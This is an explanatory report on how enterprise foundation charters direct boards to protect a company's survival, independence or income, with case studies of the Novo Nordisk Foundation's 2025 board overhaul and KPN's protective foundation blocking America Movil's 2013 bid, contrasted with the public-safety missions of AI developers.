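# Foundation charters that protect a company and AI missions that protect the public

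## What a charter tells a board to protect

An enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, is a nonprofit without owners that holds voting control of a business. The form is most common in northern Europe. *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022) lists Robert Bosch, Rolex, Carlsberg, Ikea and India's Tata Group among the companies that foundations ultimately own. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that in Denmark such foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations and 70% of the stock market's value.

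A founder who sets up a foundation writes down what its board must pursue. The instructions usually concern the company itself: keep it going, keep it independent, or spend its profits on a named cause. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, have also given a nonprofit or a trust power over a business. Like a foundation, this arrangement loosens shareholders' hold over directors, but the two companies' missions concern the effect of AI on the public. Pursuing them could mean slowing down or giving up revenue to protect people who have no stake in the company.

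### How a founder gives a company away

The founder, usually near the end of a career, transfers a controlling block of shares to a new foundation instead of leaving it to heirs or selling it to investors. *What is Enterprise Foundation?*, a guide from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School, mentions motives such as stable ownership, lower inheritance tax, a lack of heirs and a wish to give something back. Under Danish law the founder cannot reclaim the shares. Most European countries have a similar rule, though Austria lets founders reserve a right to revoke the gift.

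After the transfer, the foundation owns the company. The foundation is a legal person, like a company, but it has no shareholders or members, so nobody owns it. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a draft that national legislators can borrow from, bases its definition on these features. The foundation may earn any amount, but it may not give its earnings to the people who run it, apart from reasonable pay. Countries without this legal form use similar arrangements. In England, for example, a charitable trust can hold the shares. In the United States, a 1969 tax law made it very costly for most private foundations to hold more than 20% of a company, so American examples often involve trusts and public charities, which face fewer limits.

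The founder chooses the first board. After that, members generally choose their own successors, making the board self-appointing. Some charters reserve a seat for the founder's descendants or let an outside body fill one. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Board members normally receive a fixed fee, with no shares or options in the company, and the foundation has no shareholders to vote them out.

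A public authority can often remove board members, but only on narrow grounds. In most of Europe, a regulator or court checks whether the board obeys the law and the foundation's charter. It cannot overrule a decision merely because it was bad for business. The charter therefore matters more than the equivalent document of an ordinary company, whose shareholders can give the board new instructions.

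### Votes without profits

A foundation can control a company without receiving most of its profits. The common method is to issue two classes of shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The foundation keeps 20 A shares with ten votes each, and the public buys 80 B shares with one vote each. The foundation then has 200 of the 280 votes, about 71%, and collects 20% of any dividend.

Real companies have gaps of this size and larger. The figures below come from *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), by the legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg.

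| Company | Body with voting control | Its share of votes | Its share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg | Carlsberg Foundation | 76% | 29% |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 77% | 28% |
| Maersk | A.P. Møller Foundation | 51% | 41% |
| Robert Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG | 93% | 0.01% |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% at most |

At Bosch, the German engineering group, a separate charitable foundation has the right to 94% of the profits. At Patagonia, an American clothing company, a nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective has the right to 98%. Separating control from profits affects who pays for a costly decision. If the Carlsberg Foundation used its votes to make the brewery forgo profit, it would bear 29% of the loss and other shareholders would bear the rest. The trust that controls Patagonia would bear almost none of the loss from a similar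 decision there.

A nonprofit can also have only partial control of a company. Cafédirect, a British seller of fair-trade coffee, has given a nonprofit a single "golden share", which lets the nonprofit veto changes that would compromise the company's mission. The nonprofit does not run the business and has little or no claim on its profits.

### The terms that bind a board

The purpose clause of a deed, charter or certificate sets out what the organisation exists to do, and so what its board must pursue. Hansmann and Thomsen give the charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, as a typical example. The foundation's purpose is to secure the economic basis for the "continuation and development" of the Hempel companies. It gives money to cultural, scientific or humanitarian causes only in so far as the board has achieved that, so a board that cannot afford both must look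 after the company first.

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a director or trustee to act with loyalty and care for a person, an organization or a purpose. A foundation's board members owe this duty to the foundation and its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg cite a Danish foundation that spent all its income maintaining a holiday house used mainly by its board members. The Danish authority intervened, and the board had to sell the house.

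Two American legal forms have some of the same effects as a foundation charter. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. For example, a clothing maker could name clean rivers as its public benefit, and its directors could then weigh cleaner rivers against the extra cost of a safer dye. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Such a company still has owners, and its directors' duty to balance the three considerations does not rank them.

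A purpose trust is run to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit named people. Since 2008, Delaware has allowed such trusts to last forever, even when their purpose is not charitable. The trust that votes Patagonia's shares exists to keep the company committed to its environmental aims, so its trustees must serve those aims rather than a family or a school.

### Four things a purpose can protect

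Some purpose clauses protect the firm's survival. Hempel's does, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has a comparable duty to provide a stable basis for a pharmaceutical company. Lawyers disagree about whether a foundation's only purpose can be to run a business. Sweden seems to accept this, but the prevailing German view is that a foundation's assets, including the company, must serve some purpose beyond themselves.

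Charters often combine independence with survival, but they are separate aims. A company can survive a takeover with its factories open and its staff employed, yet lose the power to decide its own future. A board with a duty to preserve independence has reason to refuse even a generous and well-meaning buyer. Many charters require the foundation to keep a majority of the company. The European Law Institute reports that where a charter names the business the foundation must control, the board can generally sell only for compelling reasons.

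Other clauses protect the income of named beneficiaries. The Hershey Trust controls an American chocolate company and uses its profits to pay for a school for children in need. Such a clause protects the company less firmly than one about the company itself, because the board may find a better way to fund the beneficiaries. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of the drug company Wellcome. Its trustees came to think that relying on one firm was too risky for a charity with grants to pay, and in 1995 they sold the last of their shares to Glaxo and moved to a diversified portfolio. The European Law Institute does not count such a sale as a change of purpose if the charter requires only the giving.

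All three are company-preserving purposes, which direct the board to protect the firm's survival, its independence or the income it yields. A harm-preventing purpose directs the board to keep the wider public safe, even when doing so hurts the company. It aims to prevent outside harm, meaning damage to people who are not the company's owners, staff, customers or named beneficiaries.

The Norwegian foundation Det Norske Veritas comes close to this. It exists to safeguard life, property and the environment, and it owns a company that certifies ships and energy installations. But the company's customers pay for careful inspection, so safety and revenue mostly go together. An AI developer is in a harder position because the product it sells may be the source of the danger.

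A foundation can give money to the public without having a purpose of preventing harm. The Carlsberg Foundation pays for scientific research, while the brewery sells beer much as its rivals do. In a survey of companies, Eldar and Ørberg record no social mission for the businesses of Carlsberg, Ikea, Rolex, Bosch or Novo Nordisk. The mission belongs to the foundation, which pursues it with money from the business.

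### Control for income and control for a social aim

Eldar and Ørberg base their theory on this difference. They ask why a charity would run a business when it could spread its investments widely and take less risk, and they find two answers.

Eldar and Ørberg use the term "income-generating for-profit" for a business that a nonprofit controls to get a steady flow of cash. When markets fall, a charity with an ordinary portfolio receives smaller dividends and can raise less by selling shares. People keep buying from a brewery or a maker of essential medicines in a recession, and a charity that controls one has the votes to set its dividend. Such companies compete and seek profit like any other. Eldar and Ørberg compare them to family firms, which also have to choose between spending this year's profit and reinvesting it.

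In a socially oriented for-profit, the nonprofit controls the business so that the business itself pursues a social aim. Some of these companies deal with people whom ordinary firms turn away. Greyston Bakery in the United States, for example, hires without interviews or background checks. Others supply a public good that the law does not require, such as cleaner production. Eldar and Ørberg count the responsible development of AI as such a good, and they put Anthropic in this group, along with OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring. A nonprofit might do such work directly, but it cannot sell shares to raise capital, and it could lose its tax exemption if it ran a highly commercial business. It therefore sets up a company and keeps the votes, so that investors cannot drop the social aim when it becomes expensive.

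Each arrangement can drift from its purpose differently. An income-generating company risks nonprofit mission drift, in which the money does not reach the people it is for. The company may keep its earnings to grow, or the foundation may collect them and not give them away. This used to be common. A Danish government survey found that 64.4% of enterprise foundations gave away nothing in 1982, and that 78% of the income went into building up their own finances. Denmark passed a law on foundations in 1984, and its regulator has since intervened where payouts were too low. In one case, a foundation owned all of a company that paid out only 6% of its surplus, and just half of that went to the foundation's stated purposes. Eldar and Ørberg think hoarding by foundations is now largely solved in the main legal systems that allow this kind of control.

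Eldar and Ørberg are much less confident about for-profit mission drift, in which a socially oriented company pursues profit and lets its social aim lapse. A fair-trade importer, for example, might start buying only from large, well-established farms. The temptation never quite goes away, because the social aim costs money, and outside investors increase the temptation. If the company depends on an investor's capital, the nonprofit may have all the votes and still be unable to use them. Their main example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive and then gave way after Microsoft intervened.

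The two kinds of drift also differ in the harm they do. A company that keeps its profits may be able to fund larger gifts later, so the beneficiaries may only have to wait. A socially oriented company that grows while neglecting its aim offers no such later benefit. Its failure is also harder to see, especially if its aim is to prevent disasters, because no one can count the disasters that did not happen the way an inspector can count a bank's loans to poor borrowers.

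Other scholars see a less sharp distinction. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, argue that a shared purpose can partly replace shareholders by restraining managers and motivating staff. Eldar and Ørberg object that this merges two different things, and they doubt that companies such as Ikea and Carlsberg behave better than their competitors. Part of their evidence is weak because they compare employee ratings at Carlsberg with those at Heineken, which Hansmann and Thomsen also list as foundation-owned. The European Law Institute is more favourable, citing research in which foundation-owned companies treat employees better and score higher on sustainability. Several enterprise foundations, including those behind Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped fund its project. Even if the favourable view is right, treating staff well is a much smaller commitment than giving up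 the company to protect strangers.

One organisation can combine both models. Patagonia's profits pay for conservation, and the trust that holds the votes exists to keep the clothing business environmentally sound. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Is It Really About Purpose?*, note that this can cause strain, because money spent on outside causes is not available for improving the business. Both are good uses of profit, but a board can also face a choice in which the company itself is at stake.

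Suppose a company depends on a single AI model for its income. Its safety staff conclude that the next version would probably help criminals shut down hospital computer systems, and that fixing the fault would take a year. The company's loans fall due in six months, and only the new version will earn enough to repay them. The board must either release the model with the fault or let the company fail. Under a clause like Hempel's, the board's stated task is to keep the company going, with no mention of the hospitals, whereas under a clause that puts public safety first, it is to prevent the harm even if the company fails.

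## The Novo Nordisk Foundation: a stable basis for a company

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company behind the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and has a duty much like the Hempel Foundation's. According to *Novo Nordisk 09* (2023), a company history from Copenhagen Business School, three bodies from the Danish insulin industry merged in 1989 to create the foundation in its present form, with the task of providing a stable basis for the business and supporting science. In November 2025, after most of the company's old directors had stepped down under pressure, the foundation used its votes to put its own chair at the head of the company.

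### The company and the grants

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association*, in the version its board adopted in September 2024, list four objects. The first is to provide "a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk and of Novonesis, which makes enzymes and other biological products. This object also covers any other company in which the foundation's holding company, Novo Holdings, has a material stake or influence. The remaining three are to give grants for medical research, for hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and for other scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

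Unlike Hempel's charter, the articles do not rank these objects, but a separate clause gives the company some priority in practice. The board must build up reasonable reserves, partly so that the foundation can keep control by buying new shares whenever Novo Nordisk or Novonesis raises capital. The board decides how large these reserves should be, and the money in them is not available for grants.

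Another clause requires the foundation to vote against any proposal to narrow the objects of Novo Nordisk unless two thirds of the foundation's board and the Danish authorities have approved. The reference to research could also matter in a dispute with investors. Thielst (2026), in *Novo forsøger at genvinde tillid*, reports that Kurt Kara, a Danish fund manager who had sold his Novo Nordisk shares, wanted the company to give up its own research and become a competent manufacturer. That might be good for shareholders, but a foundation with a duty to support the company's research could hardly vote for it.

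None of the four objects concerns harm the company might cause. The foundation's board would still have good reason to act if Novo Nordisk sold a dangerous drug, because lawsuits and a loss of trust could ruin the business. But its duty under the first object would be to the business, so it would have much less reason to act on a harm that didn't affect the company's finances.

*The Charters of Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen and Degn, 2014) describes an earlier version of the foundation's articles that also required it to earn a satisfactory return and to make sure that the companies followed the group's vision and values. The 2024 articles contain neither requirement.

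### When a foundation may give up control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings and may never sell it. It must also stop Novo Holdings from selling any of its A shares in Novo Nordisk, which carry most of the votes. It may trade the B shares much more freely. Novo Nordisk gives the holdings in November 2024 as follows:

| Shares held by Novo Holdings | Share of capital | Share of votes |
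|---|---|---|
| A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Total | 28.05% | 77.28% |

The foundation could therefore sell every B share and still have more than three quarters of the votes.

The articles allow the foundation to give up majority control only if Novo Nordisk needs new capital or wants to merge, and only as far as the board thinks necessary to maintain and develop an internationally competitive business. Two thirds of the board must agree, the Danish foundation authority must consent, and the foundation must still try to keep a material influence. The foundation can therefore put the company's strength ahead of its own power over the company.

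The Carlsberg Foundation shows why such an exception is useful. Thomsen and Degn report that its charter required it to own 51% of Carlsberg's share capital. A rule about capital is much stricter than a rule about votes, because the foundation can't meet it by holding shares with extra votes. Suppose a foundation owns 51 of a brewery's 100 shares, and the brewery issues another 100 to buy a rival. The foundation must buy 51 of the new shares to stay at 51%. If it can afford only 10, it ends up with 61 of 200 shares, or 30.5%. Under a strict rule, the brewery could issue new shares only if the foundation could afford 51% of them, so a clause meant to protect the company would limit its growth.

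Carlsberg's charter lets its foundation go below the 51% minimum if the good of the company requires it, as long as the foundation remains a significant shareholder. The foundation's 29% share of the profits shows that it has gone well below that minimum.

Carlsberg also shows that the duty to look after a company need not be in the purpose clause. Thomsen and Degn list the foundation's purposes as running the Carlsberg Laboratory, promoting science, maintaining a museum of national history and giving to socially useful causes, but not looking after the brewery. The holding rule protects the brewery, as does an instruction to uphold the founder's motto, which puts perfecting the beer above immediate profit.

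### What Danish law supervises

The Danish Business Authority supervises the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Like its counterparts elsewhere in Europe, it checks whether a foundation follows the law, not whether its business decisions are sound. Under the law that Denmark prepared for 2015, as Thomsen and Degn describe it, a foundation's board can propose changes to its charter, but the authority must approve them. A change of purpose also needs special permission from the Ministry of Justice's Department of Civil Affairs. The authority may itself alter a provision that has become impossible to carry out or clearly inappropriate. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's own articles require two thirds of the board's votes for most amendments, and all of them to change the four objects or dissolve the foundation. One dissenting member can therefore block the board from changing the "stable basis" clause. Novo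 Nordisk's other shareholders have no vote on these changes.

The articles have no procedure for removing a board member mid-term, but terms last only one year. Members may stand again until they turn 75, and each election requires a two-thirds majority of the board, so colleagues can decline to re-elect a member at the next annual meeting for any reason. The authorities can act against a member only on much narrower grounds, as in most of Europe.

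Danish law also partly separates the foundation from the company. The chair of a foundation may not be an executive of a company that the foundation controls, but may lead that company's board of directors, which supervises the executives. National guidelines recommend that most members of a foundation's board should not also be directors or executives of the company, but a foundation may depart from them if it explains why. Among the 118 Danish charters that Thomsen and Degn examined, 27% required some overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board or management in 2014, and 11% required some separation.

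### The replacement of the directors in 2025

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. It then lost its lead to the American firm Eli Lilly after supply shortages, commercial mistakes and competition from copycat drugs. BNN Bloomberg (2025) describes several profit warnings, a falling share price and slower sales growth. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the foundation since 2018, thought the directors had reacted too slowly to the decline in the United States. In the summer of 2025 he pressed them to name a new chief executive sooner. They chose Mike Doustdar, who began a large round of layoffs.

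The foundation and the directors both supported Doustdar, but they disagreed about the board. In its announcement of 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) said that the directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep continuity, while the foundation wanted a much more extensive change. The foundation also did not want to wait for the next annual meeting, which was five months away.

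The directors called an extraordinary meeting, and their announcement referred openly to the foundation's voting majority. Other shareholders could object, but even together they could not outvote the foundation, which had more than three votes for every one of theirs. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79% of the company, abstained without giving a reason, as The Financial Express (2025) reported. The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against the changes, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025).

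At the meeting on 14 November, Helge Lund, the chair, and six other directors stepped down. The shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, Cees de Jong as vice chair and two further directors, as Novo Nordisk (2025) announced. One of the foundation's candidates, Mikael Dolsten, had withdrawn before the vote. Four employee representatives stayed on. Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was the only shareholder-elected director who remained from the old board. The foundation's chair and the head of its holding company thus held two of the five shareholder-elected seats.

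The outgoing directors defended their record at the meeting by saying that the company's market value had doubled since 2020 and that sales had risen 129%, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) EGM 2025 summary* (2026). Lund told shareholders that the two boards could not agree on principles of governance or on who should sit on the board.

Much of the criticism concerned Sørensen's role as chair of both the foundation and the company, which no one had held before. A foundation's board is supposed to watch over the company, and that is harder when the same person chairs both boards. Sørensen promised to attend to the interests of all shareholders and to serve for only two to three years. According to BioSpace, he also told investors that the foundation did not want this kind of arrangement for the long term. He stepped down as chair of Novo Holdings but remained chair of the foundation.

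Some of the sharpest criticism came from Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation. In *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026), she says that she would never do the same. To her, the affair confirmed that her foundation should do the opposite. She thought it should understand Carlsberg's market, have advisers ready for a crisis and tell the company in advance about any "red lines". Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned in the same article that the case could harm foreign investors' view of Danish foundations that own listed companies.

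### The purpose that the foundation invoked

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) announced that Sørensen would help the new management regain the company's growth and then find a chair who could lead it into the 2030s. Sørensen defended the early meeting as "in the best interest of the company and its shareholders". The announcement did not cite the clause about a stable basis.

The decision nevertheless fits that clause. A drug company that keeps falling behind a rival may eventually be unable to pay for research, and an owner with a duty to support its activities has reason to intervene. The foundation's grants were also at risk, since Novo Holdings earns the returns that pay for them, but the foundation did not give this as its reason. The foundation fully supported the plan. The layoffs did not count against it, because the foundation's first object protects the company's activities, and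 these would continue with fewer people.

A board could also have read the same clause as a reason not to force out a majority of directors within weeks, which is not an obvious way to provide stability. The Carlsberg Foundation's chair, who works under the same Danish law, rejected the method outright. The clause requires the foundation to look after the company's welfare but lets the foundation's board decide whether the company needs patience or abrupt change.

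Results up to late 2026 do not show who was right. Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026) reported that Novo Nordisk earned a net profit of 86.3 billion kroner in the first nine months of the year, 14% more than in the same period of 2025. In the third quarter, however, net profit fell 16% to 16.74 billion kroner, according to *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). The company had written 8.7 billion kroner off the value of an experimental drug and its manufacturing assets. Without such items, operating profit rose 34%.

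Novo Nordisk now expects its adjusted sales and operating profit for the year to end within 2% of their 2025 level, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6%. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to a pill version of Wegovy, which earned 5.39 billion kroner in the quarter. The new directors can take credit for how the company has sold the pill, but hardly for developing it, because it went on sale in the United States only a few months after they arrived. Meanwhile, Eli Lilly is still taking market share in injections, and patents on the main ingredient of Wegovy and Ozempic have expired in India, Canada and Brazil.

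Thielst reports that Kara and another investor, Jens Løgstrup, had already sold their shares after the company made acquisitions instead of buying back its own stock. The foundation cannot do the same with its A shares, because its articles forbid it to sell them.

### How charters change

Danish charters can change noticeably within a few years, so a founder's charter may not bind the board for good. Thomsen and Degn compared the charters of the same 118 foundations in 2010 and 2014 and found that most provisions stayed the same. The table gives the share of charters that contained each provision.

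| Provision | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing or running the company is a purpose | 66% | 64% |
| The foundation may sell the company | 34% | 46% |
| The foundation may not sell the company | 19% | 11% |
| The foundation has a general charitable purpose | 81% | 86% |
| The foundation or company must be careful about risk | 41% | 52% |
| The board elects its own members | 81% | 90% |

The small fall in the first row could easily be chance, but the other changes are statistically significant. The foundations mostly kept their companies' welfare as a purpose, but many gained more freedom to sell. Boards propose the amendments, which may explain why the changes widened their choices. However, the authority had to approve each amendment, and some may have reflected hard times, since a company in trouble after the financial crisis might have needed a buyer.

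Foundations with a business purpose in their charters also had more profitable companies, which earned a return on assets of 3.5% in 2010, compared with roughly zero where the charter had no such purpose. Thomsen and Degn suggest that the clause may keep a board's attention on the business. They think it less likely that foundations with strong companies come to stress the business in their charters, but this comparison cannot rule that out.

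### Profit, growth and risk

Economists have long had reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since their boards have no money of their own at stake and need not fear a takeover. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, Schröder and Thomsen (2025) tested this using data from 2001 to 2020 on 296 listed companies, 97 of them controlled by foundations. A company counted as foundation-owned if a foundation was its largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. Schröder and Thomsen matched these companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries.

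The foundation-owned companies did better on both main measures. Their return on assets, measured as earnings before interest, tax and depreciation as a share of total assets, averaged 12.1%, against 10% for the others. Their Tobin's q (the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by the assets in its accounts) averaged 1.63, against 1.32. A higher q means that investors expect more from the same assets. After adjusting for differences such as age, debt and industry, Schröder and Thomsen put the advantage in return on assets at 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points.

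The study does not test whether foundation-owned companies grow faster. It uses sales growth only as a control, to make the companies more comparable. Foundation-owned companies do invest more, with capital spending higher by about 1.1% of assets, where the average company spent 7.6%. The best evidence on risk comes from the financial crisis. The market value of foundation-owned companies held up better in 2009 and 2010 than that of similar companies. They also seem to have cut fewer jobs, though the sample was small and this result is weak.

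Foundation-owned companies may perform well because their founders had successful businesses to give away, rather than because foundation ownership improved them. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, while unusually high profits normally fade within about five. This is a fair answer to the concern about which companies founders gave away, but it does not fully account for foundation-owned companies that may have since failed or been sold, and so dropped out of the comparison. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership can compete with other forms.

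Earlier studies that Hansmann and Thomsen summarise found roughly equal profitability, so the advantage may depend on the sample. Their own study compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using an index of how clearly a foundation's structure leads its directors to focus on the company's performance, much as an owner would. Companies with a higher index score did better. This may be because such directors are harder for the company's managers to win over, or because they identify more strongly with the founder's role. The study measures success by the company's own performance.

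The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Carlsberg Foundation helped fund both Thomsen and Degn's study and Schröder and Thomsen's. Replication by researchers with other funding would be valuable, though the foundations' support does not make the numbers wrong. The performance data also end before Wegovy went on sale, so they do not show how a foundation-owned company handles a boom and slump like Novo Nordisk's.

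### Concern for outsiders or long-term self-interest

In a separate study, Schröder and Thomsen compared companies' environmental and social scores across 28 countries, counting a company as foundation-owned if a foundation held at least 10% of it. Foundation-owned companies scored higher, perhaps because a board without shareholders to please cares more about the public.

Such scores, however, usually combine several kinds of good conduct. Safe working conditions help employees, reliable products help customers, and lower emissions help people who may have no connection with the company. The first two can easily pay for themselves, and so can the third when it saves fuel or helps the company avoid regulatory action. A company that expects to exist in fifty years has more time to collect those gains than one whose investors may leave next month. Such a company could earn a high score without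 accepting a lasting loss for someone else's sake.

The financial results fit this explanation rather well. If foundation-owned companies regularly gave up profit to protect outsiders, their returns should show some sign of it, yet they are as good as their competitors' or better. The companies' advantage is also larger in medicine and the life sciences, where customers find it hard to judge quality. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that customers there value an owner with less reason to exploit them. If so, a company's restraint helps it sell its products, because customers trust it more.

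None of this shows that the boards are indifferent to strangers. People can do the right thing for several reasons, and we can't tell from an average across hundreds of companies which reason a director had. To distinguish concern for outsiders from concern for the company's long-term profit, we would need cases in which protecting outsiders costs the company money it will never get back. For example, a brewer that gives up some of this year's profit to make better beer, as Carlsberg's founder wished, may win loyal drinkers later. If it sold less beer so that fewer people died in drunk-driving accidents, it would protect many people who never bought its beer, and it might never recover the lost sales.

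## KPN's protective foundation: keeping a company independent

Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which always controls most of the votes in its company, a Dutch protective foundation normally owns no shares and so has no votes. It holds an option to buy a large block of new shares from a listed company if somebody threatens that company. In August 2013, the foundation attached to KPN, the former Dutch telephone monopoly, used its option against América Móvil, a Mexican telecoms group that wanted control of KPN. The foundation gave up the shares the following March.

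### An option in place of a shareholding

More than half of Dutch listed companies can defend themselves this way, according to the law firm Buren's *Dutch Cabinet proposal for 'legal time out' in case of hostile takeovers* (2018). The company creates a class of preference shares and gets its shareholders' authorization to issue them, usually before it lists. It then grants a foundation with its own board an option on those shares. *The Dutch Poison Pill* (Chazen and Werdmuller, 2015) reports that these boards often appoint their own members and typically include former chief executives and law professors.

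The preference shares pay a limited dividend and give no claim to the rest of the company's profits. They are worth little as an investment, so the company can issue them at their nominal value, an accounting figure that is usually far below the market price. The foundation has to pay only a quarter of that amount at the start. It borrows the money from a bank, and the dividend covers the interest. But each preference share carries a vote. An American "poison pill" deters a bidder by making the bidder's shares worth less, whereas the Dutch version reduces only the bidder's share of the votes.

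Foundations rarely exercise these options, because the existence of an option is usually enough to keep a hostile bidder away. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four cases in the 15 years to 2015.

KPN's protective foundation dates from 1994, when the Dutch state privatised the company and listed its shares. The state kept a special share until 2006, which gave it a say over fundamental changes to KPN's structure. The foundation, called Foundation Preference Shares B KPN in English, remained after 2006. Its object is to represent the interests of KPN and all its stakeholders, partly by protecting the company from "influences that might threaten the continuity, independence or identity of KPN".

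The Dutch text of the clause, which Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013) included in its announcement of the intervention, is a little narrower and covers only threats to continuity, independence or identity that conflict with the interests of KPN and the people involved with it. The foundation could therefore accept a takeover that it thought would serve those interests.

KPN once had an option to make the foundation take the shares. But in April 2006, shareholders refused to renew the KPN board's authority to issue them, according to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN*. After that, only the foundation could start the defence. Its board had five members, all independent of KPN.

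### América Móvil's bid

Steins Bisschop's *Lessen uit geprivatiseerde KPN voor te privatiseren ABN* describes how América Móvil built up its stake in KPN. In May 2012 it offered €8 a share for part of the company and ended up with 27.7%. Dutch law would have required it to bid for the whole company if it had reached 30%. KPN called the offer opportunistic and much too low, but relations then improved. América Móvil took seats on KPN's supervisory board, supported an issue of new shares in February 2013 and agreed not to increase its holding unless someone bid for KPN or one of its subsidiaries.

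On 9 August 2013 América Móvil announced plans to bid for all of KPN's shares at €2.40 each. This price is not directly comparable with the earlier €8, because KPN had issued new shares in between. DutchNews' *América Móvil drops efforts to take over KPN* (2013) valued the deal at €7.2 billion. Four days after the announcement, the foundation publicly expressed concern about América Móvil's intentions, including its position on KPN's plan to sell its German subsidiary, E-Plus.

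The foundation exercised its option on 29 August and received 4,258,098,272 preference shares. The table shows the effect on voting power. It uses América Móvil's stake of 29.8% and the share numbers in *Koninklijke KPN N.V* (2013), an entry in the register of the Dutch financial regulator, AFM.

| Holder | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|
| América Móvil | 29.8% | 14.9% |
| Other ordinary shareholders | 70.2% | 35.2% |
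| The foundation | 0% | 49.9% |

To outvote the foundation, América Móvil would have had to buy virtually every ordinary share.

The nominal value was 24 cents, so the foundation paid six cents a share, for a total of about €255 million. The same number of ordinary shares at América Móvil's price would have cost €10.2 billion. Even so, this was expensive by Dutch standards. Chazen and Werdmuller say the payment is usually in the low millions, because most companies give their preference shares a much lower nominal value.

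The foundation objected mainly that América Móvil had announced its bid and sent an offer document to the regulator without first trying to agree terms with KPN. According to the foundation, good practice in the Netherlands is to negotiate a merger protocol first. This is a contract that sets out the buyer's commitments on matters such as jobs, strategy and infrastructure, how long each lasts and how the parties will enforce it. The foundation said it had acted for shareholders, employees, customers, unions and Dutch society as a whole. It also said it supported the sale of E-Plus and would hold the shares only temporarily.

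The complaint was weaker than it sounds. Dutch law lets a bidder go directly to shareholders without a protocol, and according to Chazen and Werdmuller, América Móvil was already talking to KPN's boards, the unions and the government when the foundation stepped in.

In late September the foundation hired two banks, Rabobank and Rothschild, to advise it on the financial side of the takeover (Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, *Press releases*, 2013). On 16 October the regulator approved the offer document, and América Móvil dropped the bid the same day. It blamed the foundation, while Telecompaper's *America Movil abandons KPN takeover bid* (2013) reported that KPN would not continue talks without a higher price. Both explanations are probably right. Without the foundation, América Móvil could have offered shareholders its €2.40 a share without the agreement of KPN's directors. Once the foundation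 had almost half the votes, the bid was hardly worth making without an agreement, and KPN wanted more money.

On 10 November the foundation asked KPN to call a shareholders' meeting to cancel the preference shares. Shareholders approved this on 10 January 2014, and the cancellation took effect on 21 March, almost seven months after the foundation acquired the shares. KPN repaid what the foundation had put in, plus an amount similar to a dividend (KPN, 2014). The foundation kept its power to intervene. AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN* (2014) lists a new option, also dated 21 March, on 4,270,254,663 shares.

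In its *EGM invitation to vote on cancellation preference shares B* (2013), KPN also proposed lowering the nominal value of its shares to make the defence cheaper. The preference shares now have a nominal value of four cents, so a full block would cost the foundation about €43 million up front.

América Móvil remained KPN's largest shareholder, with 27.1% at the end of 2013. KPN's chief executive, Eelco Blok, admitted that relations were still worse than before the bid, according to Telecompaper's *America Movil trims stake in KPN* (2014).

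### What Dutch courts allow

The Dutch Supreme Court set out the main limits on takeover defences in 2003, in a case known as RNA. AMS Advocaten's *Dutch anti-takeover measures* summarises them: the defence must be necessary to preserve the status quo, temporary so that there is time for further discussion, and proportionate. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026*, a guide for lawyers, gives a similar test, requiring the defence to be necessary to protect the company and its stakeholders and to be an adequate and proportionate response to the threat. A foundation could probably justify freezing the balance of votes while a company negotiates with a hostile bidder, but would find it much harder to justify doing so against a shareholder who only wanted a larger dividend.

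Courts have sometimes intervened. In 2007 two activist shareholders tried to replace the supervisory board of Stork, a Dutch company, so that it would sell some of its businesses. To stop them, Stork's foundation exercised its option. The Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, held that the option agreement covered only hostile bidders and corporate raiders, and that Stork had to cancel the foundation's shares. But it stopped the activists from removing the board during talks and appointed three neutral directors, under whom the two sides settled.

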